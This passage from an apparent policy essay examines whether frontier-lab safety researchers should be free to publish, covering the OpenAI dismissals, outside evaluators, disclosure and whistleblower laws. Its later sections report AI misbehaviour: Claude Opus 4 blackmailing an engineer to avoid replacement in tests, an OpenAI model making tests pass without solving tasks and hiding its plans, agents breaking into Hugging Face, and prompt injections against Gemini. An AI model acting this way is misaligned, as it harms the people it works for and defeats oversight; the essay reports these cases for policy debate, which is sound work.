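OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026. The dismissals concerned the rules on what safety staff may share with outsiders, not a paper, but those rules also govern what staff can put in a paper or show to a co-author elsewhere. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

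On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals by calling its policies on sensitive information "clear". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that the three broke these policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for challenging ideas, but did not say what they had done.

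Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood. He says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

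Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on OpenAI's less monitorable models. They also complain about a rumour concerning a board memo, and say nobody had raised the rumour with them.

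Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the text of the policies, the investigation's findings and the messages that Korbak and Balesni sent. METR knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Employers often say little about a dismissal because they want to protect former staff's privacy or expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence does not prove that its reasons were bad. The researchers have an obvious interest in the public believing that they lost their jobs over safety.

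Much of both accounts could be true. A company can have a clear written rule against sharing sensitive information while its staff routinely break it with their managers' knowledge. This would not explain Wang's dismissal, which depends on whether she opened the email by accident.

### When practice and rules differ

Google's practice had also drifted from its rules, as staff often ignored the two-week deadline. When managers enforced it against Gebru's critical paper, nobody else could tell whether they objected to the lateness or to the content. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI lab Google Brain, had set publication policies and pulled papers he had co-written. Responding to the dispute in *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, he argued that companies and researchers should agree on their expectations in advance and apply them consistently. Otherwise, a researcher may spend months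 on a paper before learning that she cannot publish it.

Uncertainty also affects staff whom the company has not accused of anything. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the people they used to work with were now afraid to speak and work as before. No one has measured that fear, and the three have a motive to stress it. But a scientist who does not know what led to the dismissals cannot tell which of her habits might get her fired. She will probably say less to outsiders and cut more from her drafts, even if the dismissals were justified.

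OpenAI set one clearer rule in November, when it let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The rule is restrictive, but employees can find out whether they are on the list.

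### Checking a paper without a veto

Labs could meet the accountability argument by no longer presenting papers as company statements. A scientist would publish under her own name, say where she works so that readers know how she got her data, and add that her employer has not endorsed her conclusions. Economists at the US Federal Reserve publish working papers with a notice like this, although few institutions have more influence on markets. Google accepted something similar when it gave Gebru the option of removing its employees' names from her paper, so it could evidently tolerate the same claims in public if it did not have to answer for them. A disclaimer serves readers better than removing the names, which would have hidden that Google staff helped write the paper.

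A disclaimer could also matter in court. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is the person with ultimate authority over what it says and whether to communicate it. If the company had no veto, it could argue that the scientist alone made the statement. So managers who insist on control because they are responsible may be adding to their responsibility. But a disclaimer does not help under the evidence rule, which covers what an employee says about her work whether or not the company agrees. It also cannot protect a trade secret or a user's privacy once the paper is out.

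For these reasons the company needs some review, which it could limit to accuracy and confidentiality. OpenAI has accepted such a limit for outsiders. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's report poses less risk to OpenAI than a staff paper does, because the report carries Apollo's name. A paper that a scientist published under her own name with a disclaimer would reduce the risk in a similar way.

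Accuracy is harder to limit than confidentiality as a reason for changing a paper. Google described its lawyers' edits to Carlini's paper as corrections, and a manager could present the objection that Gebru's paper was too bleak as a concern about balance. A stricter rule would make reviewers identify a false sentence and supply evidence that it is false. In the case of the failing safeguard, they could change six hours to eight if the logs showed eight, but they could not replace the finding with a remark that safeguards can degrade.

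Managers can fairly object that a paper may be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers by leaving things out, which was Dean's main complaint about Gebru's paper. The company could publish a response on the same day, which would often be enough for experts, but customers and journalists may notice only the original paper.

A deadline keeps a review from turning into a refusal, as long as the paper goes ahead if the company misses it. Reviewers do have a heavy load. In 2020 Dean counted more than 1,000 research projects in a year, according to Reuters. Even if each produced only one paper, that would be about 20 a week, and many would arrive together just before a big conference. A company could reduce the load by checking most papers quickly and sending lawyers only those that concern its own products or users.

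Google could have ended much of the argument with Gebru by giving its reasons in writing. She demanded the reviewers' comments and names. Academic journals usually send authors the comments but withhold the names, so only her demand for the names was unusual. Company lawyers dislike written reasons because an opponent could use them in court, but that risk would also discourage managers from refusing a paper for reasons they would be ashamed to defend in court.

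Finally, a scientist could appeal to people outside her reporting line. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion", and a panel that took no part in the original decision examines it. The employee may suggest candidates for the panel and ask the agency to publish the file afterwards, but a senior official still makes the decision.

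At a frontier lab, independent directors could hear such appeals. This fits the accountability argument well, since directors answer to courts and shareholders at least as much as a research manager does. They also have less to lose than a product leader whose work a paper criticises. OpenAI's three researchers addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies only after OpenAI had fired them. Directors may be slow and often know too little to judge a technical dispute, so they would need expert advisers.

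### Microsoft Research as a test

Microsoft has run a research division on a largely academic model since 1991. Its scientists have generally decided what to submit to journals and conferences without a manager approving the content. Microsoft has been a listed company throughout, with far more customers than any AI lab had until recently.

Microsoft did not stop Gebru from publishing a paper that exposed flaws in one of its products. Before joining Google, she was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, and in February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's was wrong for 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and for none of the lighter-skinned men. The paper named the product and gave Microsoft Research as Gebru's affiliation. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that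 it had cut the error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Less than three years later, Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a survey of mostly published research.

The practice has also embarrassed Microsoft. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft researchers in Beijing had written papers with academics at a university run by the Chinese military, including work with possible uses in surveillance. Microsoft answered that the research complied with the law and that publishing it ensured transparency. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a prominent paper on quantum computing by a team led by a Microsoft employee, after outside physicists found that it omitted data that undermined its claim. The errors damaged the reputation of Microsoft's quantum programme, but the company continued it.

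A firm can therefore survive without a veto over its scientists' papers, even papers that criticise its products. The comparison with frontier labs is imperfect because most scientists at Microsoft Research did not work closely with the company's products and secrets. Safety researchers at a frontier lab study its most valuable unreleased models, so reviewers would need to check more of their writing for confidential material.

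Microsoft researchers' freedom to publish also looks more like a custom than a right. In 2014 the company closed its Silicon Valley research laboratory during a round of layoffs, and the scientists' freedom to publish did not protect their jobs. Microsoft has since become a large shareholder in OpenAI and begun training its own large models in a separate division, Microsoft AI, where the custom does not automatically apply.

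Microsoft controls the release of models, which is riskier than publishing papers. In April 2024 some of its researchers released an open-weight model, WizardLM-2, and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. It is unclear how freely Microsoft's scientists could now publish a damaging result about one of the company's own frontier models. *Gender Shades* came out before Microsoft had such models to protect. If managers have since restricted publication more tightly, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a researcher whose paper had been blocked.

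## The view that the duty is to the public and can be met by other means

Some people agree that frontier labs' public mission and exclusive access to their models create a duty, but hold that the labs owe it to the public and can fulfil it without giving any scientist a protected publication right. They think labs should work like listed companies. A listed company owes its investors accurate accounts, but few would say it owes each of its accountants the right to publish them. The company publishes the accounts itself, an outside auditor checks them, and the law protects an accountant who reports fraud to the authorities.

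This arrangement could serve the public better than scientists' papers do, because a company can report on every model it builds, while a scientist publishes only when she finds the time and only on what she happened to study. It also lets managers check what goes out under the company's name. But it depends on company reports, outside evaluators and whistleblower law bringing out the facts that a blocked paper would have contained, such as the failure of the safeguard after six hours.

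### What the company must disclose

System cards began as a voluntary practice. California made part of that practice compulsory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of that risk and describes how far outside evaluators were involved.

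The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

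Whether the company has to report the failing safeguard therefore depends on the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. The act requires the company to report the failure if the safeguard is meant to stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen, but not if it is meant to stop the model from giving dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time. The report is due at release, so a company that discovers the failure three months later does not have to publish another until it releases a new or substantially modified model.

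A company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses only internally. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so officials will know something about models that outsiders cannot test, but the public will not.

Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. Nearly all the listed kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in under California law would depend on whether it fits this exception, which is debatable.

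New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first set the act's harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments aligned the act with California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them.

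The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Most of the required documents go to the AI Office, not the public. The code of practice that most large labs have signed requires them to publish only summaries of their risk reports, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

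The labs publish some things that no statute requires. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders have learned a lot from these cases. But OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose and when, and nobody outside the company has a full record to check them against.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that go beyond its system cards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put the speed-up at slightly under double and suspected that this was an overestimate, but thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The two versions do not contradict each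 other, but a reader of the public one would have thought Anthropic surer than it was. A scientist who had worked on the estimate could have pointed out this kind of difference.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The public learned about the private wording because METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had read both versions. Evaluators sometimes publish verdicts that the company would not have written. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, then revised its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence METR had that ordinary readers did not, including five passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. After reading the August report, METR agreed with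 Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Evaluators can do this only if the lab lets them publish, and both labs sought control over evaluators' reports even as they promised editorial freedom in September 2026. According to Reuters, the labs feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. According to Stan, both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that.

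The story relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic confirmed that it signs off on reports by new firms. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year when it published a short review of another part of the August risk report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic still had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones on 15 October. An unused veto may still make an author more cautious, but METR had already published one unwelcome verdict on Anthropic that year.

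More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had by then set out what they thought credible evaluation requires. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with the lab and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
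- Each lab should admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings and evidence. The lab may ask for cuts only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
- The lab should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should not depend on its goodwill.
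- Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees.

Anthropic's new terms for outside evaluators meet much of this duty. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six evaluators had moved in and that the company could not veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require the removal of sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

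Anthropic's power to remove evidence mattered a great deal in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff who worked on the question judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the field had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

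A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December and accepted that the cuts made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Even a committee of an elected legislature had so far received the verdict but not the evidence behind it. The conditions that Hinton backed might not have changed this, since Anthropic could argue that the cuts protected critical intellectual property.

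Investors can accept an auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence because auditors apply detailed public standards, so investors know roughly what the verdict means. AI has no comparable standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the removed evidence. When experts disagree about what data mean, more experts need to see the data, and scientific publication is a better way to show it to them than an evaluator's summary.

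OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz called the four good choices but concluded that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work.

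METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. They spent six days at the company and saw more than 1,000 records of the agents' activity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). After OpenAI commented on their draft, they changed its structure, emphasis and tone, but they said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions. Google's scientists went through something somewhat similar in publication review, but the evaluators could tell readers about it.

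Money may influence evaluators as well. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

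Nonprofits are not free of such pressures. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, which the letter held up as an example. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard misses pending job offers and cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the lab will invite it back. His evidence is an invented story about siblings at a lab and an evaluator, so it shows a gap in the rules but not that anyone has exploited it. METR's unwelcome verdicts are some evidence that nonprofits can resist these pressures.

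In September 2026 the labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before there is a common standard to audit against. Neither deadline settles what the auditors may publish.

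### Whom whistleblower law protects

If the company leaves a danger out of its reports and the evaluators miss it, the scientist can still report it herself. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, argued in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the law did not adequately protect them. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover lawbreaking, they wrote, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Hinton and Russell endorsed this letter too.

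The signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibited criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that staff should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed. This was less than a protected publication right, which would let a scientist publish a result without first showing that her employer had ignored it.

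Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the signatories made few specific allegations. The accompanying press coverage included only one, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but readers could not tell whether the signatories were withholding serious facts or had none. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could use an anonymous hotline.

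Legislators have since written laws for AI workers, and some older laws also apply to them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), or a breach of the act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
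| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force; the RAISE Act adds no protection of its own | Current and former employees and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
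| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | In force | Employees and most other workers | Crime, breach of a legal duty, or danger to any person's health or safety, among others | The employer or a regulator, and the public under strict conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill that Congress has not passed | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | The company, federal agencies or Congress |

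California's law forbids labs from using contracts to stop protected employees from making such a report, and it requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only a small group of employees. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, might not have qualified because he worked on the early stages of training. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but his fears were not about lawbreaking.

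The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would protect many more people. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it covers contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models. A scientist who reasonably believed that the company was ignoring a substantial and specific danger could report the failing safeguard to a federal agency or a member of Congress, but she still could not present it at a conference.

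European law goes furthest towards letting researchers address the public. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a worker may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But most frontier safety researchers work in California or London, outside the EU.

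British law is more generous than any of the newer laws in one respect, which is that it covers danger to a single person. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A scientist at DeepMind in London who had already told her managers about a dangerous fault might be allowed to tell the press if she reasonably believed the information was substantially true, did not act for personal gain and behaved reasonably. A tribunal would decide afterwards whether she had met these conditions, so she would risk her job without knowing whether it would consider her conduct reasonable.

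### An ordinary troubling result

These laws are all meant for emergencies or lawbreaking, and much safety research is about neither. Suppose a lab's scientist finds that a common training method makes models slightly more likely to hide their reasoning. Nobody has been hurt, the company has broken no law, and the result might not replicate, but other labs use the same method and would want to know.

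California's law would require the company to publish this result only if it had relied on the result in assessing a catastrophic risk. A system card describes one model, so a general result about training methods may not fit in it. An evaluator might find the result, especially at Anthropic, where METR has employee-like access, but METR has six people there, and they are looking for the largest risks. At OpenAI, Apollo could not publish what the scientist told it unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had independent proof. If the scientist went to California's Attorney General, she would have to argue that a small change in a model's habits amounted to a specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths. Most scientists would not try, and the Attorney General would have no reason to publish the finding if they did.

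Google's study of how language models reproduce their training data is a real example. It found that a model could repeat personal details and copyrighted text, which mattered to every company training such models. But the finding involved no deaths or clear crime, and none of the laws above would have made it public. The public learned of it because Google published the paper, although the company's lawyers had weakened the wording.

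People who hold the middle position can reply that outsiders with open-weight models will find many such results themselves, though not those that depend on a lab's own checkpoints or records. They can also argue that the remedy is a broader duty on the company. A legislature could require labs to register safety studies at the start and publish a summary of each within a year, as American law does for many clinical trials, so that outsiders could see which results were missing.

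Registration suits clinical trials better than it does AI research. A trial takes years and has a protocol before the first patient joins, whereas a safety scientist may try dozens of small experiments in a week and decide later which ones amount to a study. If labs had to register everything, they would fill the register with vague entries. A simpler rule would require each lab to publish a list of the finished safety papers it had blocked or delayed for more than, say, 90 days, with a general description of each and the reason. The lab could keep its secrets, and evaluators and regulators would know what to ask about. But a company could leave a paper off the list, and the first person to notice would be the scientist who wrote it. The list would be reliable only if she could safely tell someone outside the company that her paper was missing, and none of the American laws clearly allows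 that unless the omission is itself illegal.

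## Whether labs in fact hold back safety findings

The case for a protected publication right assumes that labs sometimes block the publication of safety findings for reasons that serve only the company. Google came close to this in 2020, when its lawyers softened a paper on how language models repeat their training data and a manager told Timnit Gebru to retract hers. The labs' models have since become more dangerous, so blocking a paper could now do more harm, and their secrets have become more valuable, so managers have more reason to block one. But the evidence about recent years comes mostly from former employees and journalists' unnamed sources, and the companies deny part of it.

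A complete case of a lab holding back a safety finding would include a finished result, a scientist who wanted to publish it, and a manager who blocked, delayed or weakened it for the company's benefit. Few of the recent reports include all three.

### OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years and led its team on preparing for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he said publicly that limits on publishing were one of his reasons. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that these limits had tightened. Brundage wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

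OpenAI did not dispute Brundage's account. It wished him well and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage was a mild critic and let Sam Altman comment on a draft of his post. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought it reasonable for companies to put some constraints on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy. He also left because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. His account is good evidence that review had become a burden even for a senior researcher. But he did not identify a paper that OpenAI had blocked, so it is not evidence that the company hid a danger.

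Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what the company considered fit to publish. He could have seen this happen, but he described a trend without giving an example. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial, which did not address his claim.

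Altman had also rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to Meyer. Toner was able to publish the paper without OpenAI's permission because she worked at Georgetown University. OpenAI's own scientists did need permission, and they could infer from the rebuke that Altman would object to similar criticism from them.

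In December 2025 WIRED, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about its economists' negative findings, such as estimates of the jobs that AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economics team, had left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other economist had also left. Gizmodo reported that the head of the team answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, who is known for political damage control.

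OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want them to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that staff should offer a remedy along with any problem they report. In 2025 a former OpenAI policy researcher told an outside safety researcher that it had become far harder to publish on a problem without also publishing a solution. Forecasts of job losses are not safety findings in the usual sense, but an expectation like this would also affect safety research. The scientist with the failing safeguard, for example, might know that it stops working after six hours but not how to fix it.

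Technical safety staff seem to have had more freedom to publish than policy staff. Another former employee said that members of the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, could mostly publish as they wished. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so this account may be out of date. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. He thought OpenAI should release more of it but did not accuse anyone of suppressing it.

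### Google DeepMind

The Financial Times made the most specific allegations against any lab in April 2025, in a report on Google DeepMind by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris. They described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers and, as ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* notes, other papers that DeepMind blocked entirely. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

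According to the newspaper's sources, the unfavourable comparisons covered safety as well as capability. A result showing that Gemini is less safe than a competing model is a safety finding, and a hospital or school choosing between the two would want to know it. If the report is right, DeepMind has blocked the kind of paper that a protected right to publish is meant to free. It is harder to explain why DeepMind would block papers on OpenAI's weaknesses, since publishing them might have helped Google's sales. One source thought managers feared looking hostile to a rival. Whatever the motive, people who used OpenAI's models would have missed the warning.

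The newspaper did not name its seven sources. Seven is a large number for a story about internal rules, but not every source would have known about each blocked paper. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities, and publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaw. Google did not deny changing its rules and said its teams could still publish.

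DeepMind's staff also complain about limits on what they may say outside their papers. Wilkins reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of Google's lifetime non-disparagement clause, and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. A Google spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

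DeepMind's leaders discuss the gravest risks in public. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. So did Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer (Fortune, 2026). In the same week as the Financial Times report, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AI safety, which warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". But Fortune (2025) points out that the paper did not explain how AI might cause extinction and dealt mostly with ways to reduce the danger. A general warning about extinction applies to every developer and drives away few of Google's customers, whereas a table that ranks Gemini below a competitor on safety could drive away many. The company's openness about extinction is therefore weak evidence of how it treats such a table.

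### Anthropic

Anthropic has attracted fewer complaints of this kind. In late 2023 a prominent Anthropic researcher told an outside safety researcher that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025 another senior researcher said that staff were generally very free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Both spoke anonymously. As employees, they had reason to describe Anthropic kindly, and neither could speak for a junior scientist whose paper a manager disliked.

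Senior staff speak freely. Anthropic was not keeping its researchers to an approved message in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, wrote that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10 percent and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as either a public relations blunder or a marketing trick.

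The best-documented case of withholding at Anthropic is its removal of evidence from METR's November 2026 report on how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. People will see the removal as a justified precaution if they accept that reason, or as concealment of evidence about one of the largest risks the company creates if they don't.

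### Unflattering results that the labs did publish

The labs have also published results that make their own models look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of the runs it tried to blackmail him, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. In June *Agentic Misalignment*, also from Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. In one of them, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time.

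In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that one of the company's models had cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When the researchers trained it not to write down these plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The finding embarrassed OpenAI but was very useful to any rival tempted to train its models the same way.

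Google DeepMind's scientists published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* in May 2025, weeks after the Financial Times report. They studied attacks that hide instructions in emails or documents for Gemini to obey when it reads them. They found that more capable models were not necessarily harder to fool, and that defences which stopped fixed attacks often failed once the attackers adapted. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and OpenAI began to publish reports of its agents' misbehaviour.

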